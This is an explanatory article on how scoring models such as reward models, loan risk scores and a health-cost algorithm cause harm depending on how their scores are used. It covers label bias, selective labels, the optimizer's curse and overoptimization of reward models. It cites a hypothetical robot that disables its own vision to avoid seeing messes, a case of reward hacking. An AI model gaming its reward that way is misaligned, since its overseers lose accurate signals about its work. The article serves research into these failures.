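# How harms arise from narrow scoring models inside larger AI systems

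## Scoring models and how their outputs become actions

A scoring model is a computer model that takes an input and produces a number, a ranking or a label for one narrow purpose. Banks, hospitals, search engines, e-mail providers and AI companies all run such models. The output has an effect only when another part of the system, the consumer of the score, acts on it. For example, a rule blocks a payment, a website puts one film above another, a training process adjusts a chatbot, or a clerk refuses an application. The chain of models, rules and people between the input and the final action is called a pipeline. A pipeline can cause harm even when its scoring models work about as well as their developers had measured, partly because of how consumers use the scores.

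Scoring models come in four main kinds. A reward model rates another model's outputs, such as a chatbot's draft answers, so that developers can use the ratings to train that model or filter its outputs. A ranker scores items so that a service can show them in order, such as the films on a streaming service's home page. A risk score estimates how likely a person or case is to have some outcome, such as a loan applicant defaulting. A classifier assigns a label, as a spam filter does. These kinds overlap, and many spam filters are also risk scores because they compute a probability and compare it with a cut-off.

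Scoring models' outputs do not all mean the same thing. A default risk of 5% is an estimate of how often borrowers default, while a reward model's score has meaning only in comparison with another score. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to build a reward model. Developers collect pairs of answers in which a person or an automatic check preferred one, and fit the scores r₁ and r₂ so that the probability of preferring the first answer is exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)). A gap of 1 between the scores then means a 73% chance that the higher-scoring answer is preferred, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Adding ten to both scores does not change the prediction, so a developer who blocks every answer below 4 is relying on a zero point that training never set.

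Every scoring model also predicts a proxy in place of its target. The target is what people care about, such as whether an answer helps the person who asked. The proxy is a measurable substitute, such as which of two answers a rater chose.

### Five uses of one score

Suppose a company has twenty draft answers to one customer's question. An expert would give them marks of 0, 5, 10 and so on up to 95. The company's scoring model, which predicts the expert's marks, is exactly right for nineteen of the drafts. But it gives 98 to the worst draft, a long, confident and wrong answer that deserves 0.

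The company can compare each score with a threshold. At a threshold of 50, eleven drafts pass, ten of them good. If the company sends one of the eleven at random, the customer gets an answer worth about 66 marks on average. That is lower than it would be without the bad draft, but still higher than the 47.5 average for a random pick from all twenty.

Or it can sort the drafts by score and show the customer the top five. The wrong answer then appears first, with the four best answers right below it. The amount of harm depends on whether the customer reads past the first answer.

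If the company sends only the highest-scoring draft, the customer gets the wrong answer every time. This earns 0 marks, which is worse than choosing a draft at random, even though nineteen of the scores are correct. Picking the highest score favours drafts that the model overrates, and this effect grows with the number of drafts.

The consumer can also be a training process. In reinforcement learning, the policy is the model that chooses actions or writes answers, and training makes it more likely to produce whatever earns a high reward. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, worked out which scoring errors matter here. In the simplest version of their mathematics, the push that training gives to an answer equals the probability that the policy writes it, multiplied by how far its score exceeds the policy's current average. The score of 98 therefore has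 a negligible effect on a training run of limited length if the company's chatbot almost never writes long, confident, wrong answers. If the chatbot writes them often, training makes them even more common.

Some scoring errors even help training. In one simulation by Shang and colleagues, the best answer was worth 1, a mediocre answer 0.8 and everything else −1, and the policy began out more likely to write the mediocre answer than the best one. When it was trained on these true values, the policy came to favor the mediocre answer and progress stalled. When the mediocre answer was wrongly scored −1, the policy moved straight to the best one. If the scores were used to sort a list instead, the same error would only move a decent answer further down.

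Goodhart's law also applies to training on a score. Once people or machines work to raise a measure, it stops being a reliable guide to what it was meant to measure. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical office-cleaning robot that is rewarded when the office is free of messes and disables its own vision so that it won't find any.

The last option is to hand the score to a person, such as a support agent who decides whether to send the draft. An agent who knows the product will probably notice that the draft is wrong, but one who has ten seconds and sees a score of 98 may not. Companies can save the agent's time by passing on only the uncertain cases, which Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) discuss as the reject option in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*. This method typically treats scores close to the threshold as uncertain. A score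 of 98 is far from a threshold of 50, so the wrong draft would never reach the agent. Varshney and Alemzadeh warn that distance from the threshold is "fairly meaningless" as a sign of confidence where a model has had few or no similar training examples. They recommend sending rare kinds of cases to a person whatever the score.

### What the usual tests measure

Developers mostly judge a scoring model by component tests, which measure the model alone on fixed data. The simplest is accuracy on held-out data, the share of labelled cases kept out of training that the model gets right. With a pass mark of 50, the model in the example labels nineteen of the twenty drafts correctly, or 95%. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model scores the better item higher. Twenty drafts make 190 pairs, and the model misorders only the 19 that include the wrong answer, so its pairwise accuracy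 is 90%.

A common measure of ranking quality for yes-or-no outcomes is AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If drafts with at least 50 marks count as positive, the model's AUC is 0.90. These figures are respectable, but under one of the model's five possible uses, the customer still receives the worst draft available.

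Calibration is separate from how well a score ranks cases. A score is calibrated if, among cases given probability p, the outcome occurs in a fraction p of them. For example, about one in ten of the borrowers whom a bank rates at 10% should default. Halving every probability in a calibrated model ruins the calibration but leaves the AUC unchanged, because the order stays the same. A model that gives every borrower the average default rate is calibrated, but its scores don't distinguish higher-risk borrowers from lower-risk ones.

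Which measure is informative depends on how the score is used. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) matches measures to uses for yes-or-no decisions. AUC suits the allocation of a limited supply, such as intensive-care beds, when nobody knows in advance how many there will be. Accuracy suits a fixed threshold, but only if both kinds of error are equally bad, which is rarely so in medicine or criminal justice. If the score is calibrated, the best threshold is determined by how bad each kind of error is. For example, if missing a case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, one should act when the risk is 10% or higher. In the paper's survey of 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024, however, accuracy was the most common measure for yes-or-no classifiers at two of the three, with more than half of the papers using it.

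How a model ranks against others can depend on the test used. Guidelines recommend the preventive drug tamoxifen to women whose predicted risk of breast cancer exceeds a threshold, which different authorities set between 1.66% and 3%. Flores and colleagues compared four risk models, one of which they had tuned to a threshold of 2%. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened, was 0.0415, against 0.0263 for each of the others. It was clearly the worst of the four by this measure, which in effect averages performance over all possible thresholds, but it was the best over the thresholds that doctors use.

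All of these tests hold constant the inputs, the use and the rest of the pipeline. *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter, 2022) points out that held-out accuracy assumes that the data in use resemble the training data, and that real deployments often violate this assumption. Training a chatbot on a reward model violates it almost by design, because the training changes the answers that the reward model has to score. The paper also illustrates how harm depends on the use, with the example of a slightly inaccurate automatic essay marker. Its mistakes are minor on ungraded homework, but in a national exam the same mistakes can keep a student out of a university or a subject, even though the model and its test result are the same.

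The best measurements of how much the rest of the pipeline matters come from reward models. Malik and colleagues used 113 of them to pick the best of 16 answers by one language model, and found that a reward model's accuracy on their benchmark had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of its picks. The twenty drafts above therefore illustrate what a single error can do, but not how often picking the maximum goes wrong. When the team used 17 reward models to train a chatbot, benchmark scores predicted the results much less well. Reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good chatbots. Some top scorers often brought no improvement, because their developers had built them from a different base model than the chatbot's.

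Shang and colleagues also found only a weak link between a reward model's accuracy and the resulting improvement. They trained four small language models with 13 reward models each, and the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. Ignoring probably harmless errors in the accuracy measure usually raised the correlation, but not above 0.4. "True" quality in these experiments was another reward model's score, so the exact number deserves little weight, though the pattern held with a different judge. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls the difference between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy it produces the "proxy gap", and notes that most benchmarks still evaluate reward models in isolation.

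### Safety as a property of the system

Safety engineers met this problem long before machine learning. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT, describes the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. As the spacecraft descended, its landing legs unfolded and the movement produced spurious sensor signals, which was normal and expected. The software engineers had been told that such signals would indicate a landing, so the software shut down the descent engines and the lander crashed. Both the legs and the software had met their specifications. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident, as opposed to a component failure accident, in which some part breaks.

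The story illustrates the difference between reliability and safety. Leveson defines reliability as the probability that a thing meets its specification over time and under given conditions, and engineers can measure it for one part on a test bench. Safety is the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses. It can't be judged for a part alone, since whether a valve is safe depends on the plant around it. *Safety-III* (Leveson, 2026) gives the example of a gun that is reliable and safe when fired in an empty desert, pointing away from the shooter, but unsafe when fired in a crowded mall, even though it is just as reliable there.

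The lander's specification was arguably broken, because it should have required the software to ignore the noise from the legs. This is close to Leveson's own reading, which places the error in the design of the lander as a whole. Her distinction still matters in practice, because testing the legs and the software each against its own specification would have found no fault.

Scoring models fit this picture, except that, unlike the lander accident, an accident involving one usually includes a wrong score. A model with 90% accuracy has a known error rate, and at the time of the accident it may have been wrong no more often than its developers had measured and accepted. Whether the mistake led to a misplaced film or a refused loan depended on the rest of the pipeline.

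Sources disagree about how much good parts contribute to safety. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) treats good results on benchmarks of performance, bias or safety as necessary for responsible design, but not enough to establish that a system is safe. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) adopts Leveson's stronger claim that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. The stronger claim seems right where actions are easy to reverse. A mediocre spam filter does little damage if it moves suspect mail into a folder that the user checks, because the user can undo its mistakes. A patient who misses a treatment has no similar way to undo the mistake, so the accuracy of the score matters much more. Even so, a more accurate score would not have shown whether the hospital's threshold was sensible, or whether anyone would notice the patients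 below it. Whether good parts make a safe whole also depends on the connections between them, and on the people and rules that act on the scores.

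## When the score predicts the wrong quantity

Developers usually train and test a scoring model against labels, the recorded outcomes of past cases. The tests show how closely the scores match the labels, but not whether the label is the quantity the score's consumer needs. Organizations often choose a label from the data they already record. A streaming service uses viewing time as a proxy for value to the viewer, and an AI company uses raters' approval as a proxy for quality. Employers use their past hiring decisions, and *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) shows how models trained on such evaluations can inherit and even amplify the evaluators' biases.

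Suppose a hospital has two places in a program that gives seriously ill patients a dedicated nurse and extra appointments. Patients A and B have the same three chronic illnesses, equally severe, and patient C has only one. A lives near the clinic, sees specialists regularly and will cost the insurer $12,000 next year. B lives an hour away, works two jobs, misses appointments and will cost $7,000. C also has easy access to care and will cost $9,000. A model that perfectly forecasts these costs ranks the patients A, C, B, so the places go to A and C, although B is as ill as A and sicker than C.

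A less accurate forecast would give a better result here. Suppose the model has data on each patient's illnesses but not on their access to care. Suppose also that half of all patients have easy access, and that patients like C with poor access cost $5,000. The model's best prediction is then $9,500 for both A and B and $7,000 for C, so the two sickest patients get the places. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* cites earlier research that similarly found that removing selected inputs can improve predictions of the true outcome when labels are biased.

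### A cost score used to find the sickest patients

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found this pattern in a commercial risk score that US health systems use to choose patients for such programs. By industry estimates, tools like it score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. The researchers had the tool's inputs, its scores and the later medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, all insured, at one large academic hospital. The tool used one year's insurance claims to predict a patient's total medical costs in the next year. It did not use race as an input. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the score for the program, and asked doctors to consider everyone above the 55th.

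The score predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, later costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. An audit that compared predicted with actual costs would have found little wrong. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. At the same score, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia.

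The gap arose because the label was cost. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. They had less surgery and specialist care, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues cite earlier research on possible reasons, including transport, jobs and child care, discrimination by doctors, and distrust of the health system. Whatever the reasons, an accurate forecast of cost had to understate Black patients' illness, even with race left out of the inputs.

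The manufacturer's choice of cost as the label was understandable, because the programs exist partly to save money and costs are well measured and easy to obtain. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed a conventional validity check, because it reliably measures how much care people use. The fault appears only when someone compares the score with a separate measure of illness.

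### What a different label changes

The study's best-known figure comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients from below that cutoff, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the group above the cutoff rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, information that is not available in advance, so it shows the size of the disparity rather than what a new score would achieve.

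The researchers trained three models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. When the label was total cost, 14.1% of the patients in the top 3% were Black. The share was 21.0% when the label was avoidable cost, from emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The top 3% under the cost model accounted for 16.5% of all costs and 10.5% of all active chronic conditions. Under the model trained on chronic conditions, the figures were 12.1% and 14.8%. Finding about 40% more chronic illness is a substantial gain for a program meant to manage it, though Obermeyer and colleagues call these results notably similar across models.

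The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The company and the researchers replaced the cost label with an index of health and cost, without changing the inputs or the training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

### Scores and rules since 2019

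In 2019 the researchers and the manufacturer hoped to put a better label into a future version of the product. Other researchers have since worked on catching bad labels earlier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents a method for comparing candidate labels on small samples, and tests it on the same three labels with data from 1,024 patients. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) suggests checking a score against several acceptable proxies and against an outcome it should not be predicting. A hospital could use this to check whether its "need" score tracks spending better than it tracks illness.

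A 2024 US federal rule bars discrimination in the use of tools that support decisions about patient care. *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*, a summary by the law firm Crowell, explains that these tools include triage flowcharts as well as software. A court struck down the rule's gender-identity provisions in October 2025, but the rest remains in force, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026).

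In July 2026, the federal health department (HHS) ended "disparate-impact" liability under its Title VI regulations, which cover race, color and national origin. Such liability applies to practices with a discriminatory effect, even if nobody intended one. HHS will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intent. LeadingAge, an association of nonprofit providers of aging services, notes that the change affects only Title VI. The old regulations could have applied to a score that disadvantages Black patients by accident, but applying Title VI to such a score is now much harder.

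Hospitals are also about to lose a source of information about the scores they buy. Since January 2025, certified health-record software that offers a predictive tool has had to give users 31 facts about it, including its intended use, training data and performance. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on medical AI, reports that a new federal rule removes this requirement from December 28, 2026. The agency reasoned that clinicians rarely opened the information and that the burden of compliance discouraged investment. Most public commenters opposed the removal, some arguing that the real readers are the hospital teams that buy and oversee such tools. This objection seems strong, since a purchasing committee has more time to question a score's label than a doctor on a night shift. Once the requirement ends, the committee will have to ask for the information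 in its contracts.

### Outcomes that nobody saw

Even a well-chosen label may be missing for many of the people the score will be used on. A bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. Earlier decisions therefore determine whose outcomes appear in the data, which researchers call the selective labels problem.

Suppose 200 people with short credit histories apply to a bank for loans. Loan officers interview them all and approve the 50 with steady jobs, but don't record the reason. Five of the 50 (10%) default. Of the 150 the officers refused, 60 would have defaulted. A model trained on the bank's records learns that applicants with short credit histories carry a 10% risk, and a test on other approved loans finds the same rate. The bank then drops the interviews and lends to everyone whose predicted risk is below 15%. All 200 applicants get loans, and 65 (32.5%) default.

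The bank in this example wants to know how likely a given applicant is to default, but the model estimates how likely a similar applicant is to default if an officer has already judged them safe. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes this difference in general terms. Held-out data can't reveal the problem, because they come from the same pool of approved loans.

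The same gap appears in criminal justice, where a court can see whether a defendant misses a hearing or commits a new offense only if a judge releases that person. In medicine, doctors confirm a diagnosis only in the patients they decide to test. Statisticians have studied this as verification bias since at least 1983, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), which studies heart-attack prediction. The paper also cites a 2023 finding that testing a model only on patients with known outcomes can substantially misstate its performance in the wider population. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from child welfare, hiring, financial auditing and content moderation.

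Decisions can also change the outcomes that are recorded. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) discusses models that schools use to find students who would fail without tutoring. If a student passes because of tutoring, the records show a pass, and a model trained on them may predict that similar students will pass without help.

Lenders often respond with "reject inference", which fills in estimated outcomes for the applicants they refused. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes several versions, some of which reweight the approved cases or extrapolate from them. In the example above, extrapolating from approved applicants with short credit histories would give the same wrong figure of 10%, because the reason for the refusals is not in the data. The 2018 paper on expert consistency proposes learning from the experts' own decisions when they are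 confident and consistent. That would help the bank if the officers agreed because they knew something, but if they agreed out of prejudice, the model would copy it. A more direct remedy is for the bank to approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse. Some of them will default, and courts could hardly release dangerous defendants at random.

### Taking a score from one job to another

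A score that suits its original purpose can mislead when people use it for another. The hospital scores are a documented example, though a mild one, because the manufacturer itself offered its tool for choosing patients. Obermeyer and colleagues note that the Society of Actuaries had evaluated the ten most widely used tools, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost. An insurer could rely on such an evaluation to plan next year's budget. Hospitals used the same kind of score to decide who needed a nurse, but the evaluation had not tested the tools for that use.

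Predicting illness instead of cost narrows this gap but doesn't close it, because the program is meant to help the patients who would benefit most. Health systems assume that these are the patients with the greatest needs, but some very ill patients may gain little from extra appointments, while the same appointments may keep a moderately ill patient out of the hospital. To find out who benefits most, a hospital would have to compare similar patients with and without the program.

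### When a flawed proxy is still the better choice

A hospital that gives up a flawed score must choose its patients some other way, and doctors' judgment has flaws too. Research going back to the psychologist Paul Meehl in 1954 has found that statistical models generally predict outcomes better than people do. The hospital's own data also offer some support for using a proxy. The hospital enrolled 1.3% of its patients, and Obermeyer and colleagues simulated other ways to fill the same number of places:

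| How patients are chosen | Black patients among those chosen | Share of all active chronic conditions | Share of all costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual enrollment | 19.2% | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% | 4.4% |
| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% | 4.7% | 10.0% |
| Most predicted illness among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| Most predicted illness overall | 29.2% | 7.6% | 6.7% |

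Choosing by predicted cost would have selected patients with more illness overall than the actual process did, although slightly fewer of them would have been Black. This does not clearly show that the score was better than the doctors, because they had already seen the score and were bound by eligibility rules that the simulation ignored. Choosing by predicted illness more clearly did better than both, on every measure except cost. When a better label is this easy to obtain, outperforming the doctors is a weak reason to keep predicting cost.

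In other settings, choosing between a proxy and human judgment requires evidence that ordinary accuracy tests don't provide. The comparison needs a measure of the target that is independent of both the score and the people making the judgments, such as laboratory results for patients above and below the hospital's threshold. It also needs outcomes for people whom past decisions excluded. In the loan example, the borrowers whom the officers approved defaulted at 10%, exactly as the model predicted, so the records don't show that the interviews had kept out 60 people who would have defaulted.

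The comparison must also include the harm the decisions cause. For bail, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes an evaluation that weighs missed court dates and new crimes against the social harm of detention. A score could predict missed court dates better than judges do and still do worse in this evaluation if courts used it to detain many people who would have returned to court.

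## How choosing the highest score magnifies its errors

Even a score that predicts the right quantity contains errors, and picking the highest score favors overrated cases, as in the example of the twenty drafts. To estimate the size of this effect, suppose a chatbot writes 100 draft answers to one question, and each draft's score equals its true value plus an error. True values and errors are independent, and both follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The company sends the draft with the highest score, which AI developers call best-of-n selection (here, n = 100).

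On average the highest score is about 3.55, but the draft that earns it has a true value of only about 1.77, and the rest is error. The split is even because the most likely way to reach an extreme score here is for true value and error to contribute equally. For a score of 6, a true value of 3 with an error of 3 is about 8,000 times as likely as a true value of 0 with an error of 6. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule for normal distributions. The share of an extreme score that is true value equals the variance of the true values divided by the combined variance of true values and errors. If the errors had three times the variance of the true values, only a quarter of the score would be true value.

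### The optimizer's curse

The shortfall of 1.77 results from choosing the highest-scoring draft. The scoring model is unbiased, since its errors average zero across all drafts. But a draft with a favorable error is more likely to come first than an equally good draft with an unfavorable one, so the winner's error is positive on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that people who take unbiased estimates at face value and pick the highest should expect the chosen option to be worth less than its estimate.

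Suppose three options are all worth exactly 0, and each estimate has an error with standard deviation 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, all of it error. This expected disappointment falls to 0.54 if the true values are 1 apart and to 0.07 if they are 3 apart, according to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction of their figures. The curse is therefore strongest when options are hard to tell apart, as the leading candidates in a large pool often are.

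The curse makes the winner look better than it is, but the winner can still be the best choice. In the model above, the top-scoring draft has the highest expected true value, and drawing more drafts keeps helping, though each additional draft helps less. Going from 100 drafts to 10,000 raises the average true value of the pick from 1.77 to 2.72. The average maximum of n standard normal values is at most √(2 ln n), a standard result that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses to analyze best-of-n selection.

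Harm is more likely when a consumer relies on the size of the winning score. In some self-improvement loops, a language model proposes changes to its own system and keeps those that test well. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) analyzes a case where a change makes the system one point worse and the test's random error has a standard deviation of one point. The change passes about 16% of the time. When it does, the test overstates its effect by 1.53 points on average, so the harmful change looks like a gain of about half a point.

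Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian adjustment, which pulls each estimate toward the average according to how noisy that estimate is. In the model with 100 drafts, this means halving every score, which removes the disappointment but leaves the order unchanged. The order changes only if some scores are noisier than others. Suppose draft A scores 3 with an error variance of 1, and draft B scores 2.5 with an error variance of 0.25. The adjusted scores are 1.5 and 2, so B is the better choice. To make this correction, the company has to know which scores are noisier, and it can't learn that from a single accuracy figure.

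Correcting for noise also does not help if the model has the wrong shape. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a treatment can range from 0 to 1. The true benefit peaks between those values and is zero at 1, but the fitted model gives a treatment of 1 the highest score. If the peak is at 0.9, the model's predicted benefit at 1 is 95% of the best achievable benefit. The model is accurate and calibrated on the historical data, but choosing the treatment with the highest score puts every future case at 1, where the prediction is wrong.

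### When very large errors are not rare

Normally distributed errors are rarely very large, but some real quantities, such as financial returns, take extreme values much more often. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as the value grows. The table below shows results from the same model with normal errors and with heavy-tailed errors of the same standard deviation (a rescaled Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom). The true values are normally distributed in both cases.

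| Number of drafts | Highest score, normal errors | True value of the pick, normal errors | True value of the pick, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.12 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.26 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.65 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 0.28 |

When scoring errors are heavy-tailed, a company that picks the highest-scoring of 10,000 drafts gets a worse answer than one that picks from 10, because a very high score most likely comes from one huge error. For a score of 6, a true value of 0 with an error of 6 is more than six times as likely as a true value of 3 with an error of 3.

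Suppose a score's errors are independent of true values and have a sufficiently heavier tail. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that as the required score rises, the expected true value of the cases that reach it falls back to the average of all cases. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although the selected cases are no worse on average than random ones. If the errors are independent and sufficiently light-tailed, and true values have no upper limit, the expected true value instead grows without bound.

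Choosing the highest score can fail even when errors have light tails, if the errors depend on the true value. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, drafts with a true value between −1 and 1 get a normally distributed error with a variance of 4, and all other drafts get an exact score. The errors average zero at every true value, but the very highest scores still go to mediocre drafts because only those can have a large error.

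Something similar can happen with math problems and other questions that have right and wrong answers, which Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) studied in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*. Right answers may score higher on average, but if the scores of wrong answers vary more, a wrong answer will usually come first in a large enough pool. For normally distributed scores, the highest wrong score catches up with the highest right one at roughly

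n = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) ).

Suppose right answers score one point higher on average than wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 1. The crossover comes at about 260 answers if the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.3, but at about 7 if it is 1.5. A component test would hardly distinguish these two scoring models, since the right answer outscores the wrong one in 73% of pairs in the first case and 71% in the second.

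Yano and colleagues also scored 10,000 answers per problem with six real reward models. Right answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, and in some settings accuracy fell as the number of answers to choose from grew. Malik and colleagues chose among only 16 answers, which may partly explain why benchmark accuracy predicted the quality of the chosen answers so well in their experiments.

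### Limiting how far the model moves

Developers who train a chatbot on a reward model often try to contain its errors by keeping the chatbot close to its original version. They usually measure the distance with KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). If the new model gives an answer x the probability P(x) and the original gives it Q(x), the divergence is

KL = Σ P(x) log( P(x) / Q(x) ),

summed over all possible answers. It is zero if the two models behave identically. If training raises the probability of one answer from 1% to 50% and shrinks all others in proportion, the divergence is about 1.6 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Best-of-n selection also changes how often each answer reaches the user, and its divergence from the original model is log n − (n − 1)/n. That is 0.19 for the better of two answers and 3.6 for the best of 100.

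Developers commonly train a model to maximize its reward minus a multiple of its KL divergence from the original model. Kwa and colleagues showed that this penalty can fail if rewards are heavy-tailed. Suppose the chance that the original model's answer earns a reward above t is 1/t³ for large t. Training could raise the chance of a reward above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1%. That would add at least 10 to the average reward with a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats, less than that from choosing the better of two answers. Raising the chance of a reward above one million to 1 in 100,000 would also add at least 10, with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. If these rewards come from errors unrelated to quality, the average reward can become arbitrarily high while the answers are no better than before.

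The chance of this happening in practice depends on the reward model. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that their rewards looked light-tailed, though the results for one of them on random text were ambiguous. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, also note that common open reward models look approximately light-tailed on familiar prompts. They propose replacing KL with Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in an answer's probability more heavily. They proved that capping Rényi divergence also caps the average reward for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. In experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards, the proxy agreed more closely with a stronger reward model under Rényi divergence than under KL. For now, catastrophic Goodhart seems to be more of a warning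 about future reward signals than an explanation of known failures.

### The curves measured in 2022

Gao and colleagues measured how true quality changes with distance from the original model. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher score as better. The team trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, using best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model. Their models are several generations old, but later research still uses their experimental design.

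As the optimization went on, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. The decline is called overoptimization, the stage at which pushing the proxy score higher makes the target worse. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the gain in the gold score:

- best-of-n selection: d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

Here, a sets the initial gain and b determines how strongly overoptimization reduces it. Each method needs its own fitted values of a and b. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at a/b. If a were 1 and b were 0.2, the peak would come at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 drafts, and drawing more drafts would make the chosen answer worse. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). Its formula probably fails near d = 0, where it implies an infinite slope.

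The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and its predictions held when they checked them up to n = 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so they withstood more optimization. A KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance and had much the same effect as stopping the training early, although the team warned that this could depend on the training settings.

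Independent normal errors can't explain the decline, because true value would then keep rising with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Kwa and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion. Because the reward models they tested looked light-tailed, they suspect that the errors in Gao's experiment depended on the answers' true quality.

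### How much the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found that more training comparisons led to better results, but they had no simple formula for the improvement. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias supplied one in September 2026 in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. If developers train the proxy on M comparisons and allow a KL divergence of at most K, the achievable gain in true value grows roughly as √min(log M, K).

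The mathematical model has a large stock of possible answers, whose true values are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The proof that the gain can't grow faster has two parts.

A policy that picks answers without any information about their value gains nothing on average. If another policy's divergence from this one is at most K, an inequality from information theory shows that its gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. This limit is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

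The data also limit the gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The data contain no information about the value of any other answer, so picking one of those gains nothing on average. Even a perfect judge of the compared answers could gain no more than the best of them offers, which is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) on average. Both limits apply, so the average gain can't exceed the smaller one.

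Aouad and colleagues also showed that this growth rate is achievable. Their construction compares every pair among about √(2M) answers, so the policy can pick the best relevant answer within its divergence budget. The construction still works when comparisons are noisy, but the guaranteed gain is smaller.

Because of the logarithm, additional data raises the ceiling slowly. If a company limited by data goes from 10,000 comparisons to 1,000,000, a hundredfold increase, the ceiling rises by a factor of √(log 1,000,000 / log 10,000) = √1.5, or about 22%. Another hundredfold increase would add only about 15%. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the divergence budget grow in step with log(pM), because a smaller budget leaves information in the data unused and a larger one risks overoptimization. The theorem limits only the best possible gain, and does not predict how far quality falls when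 a developer optimizes too much.

To test the formula, the team repeated Gao's design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they drew up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n selection reached at any n. With noiseless labels, the square root of log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in this peak (R²). When noise made a third of the labels differ from the gold model's preference, it explained about 95% to 96%.

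This is strong evidence for slow growth, since a straight line in M explained only about half of the variation. The evidence for the exact formula is weaker because, for the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted about equally well, and slightly better with noisy labels. The experiment increased M by adding new prompts, so it doesn't show the effect of more comparisons per prompt.

### Proxies that cannot be hacked

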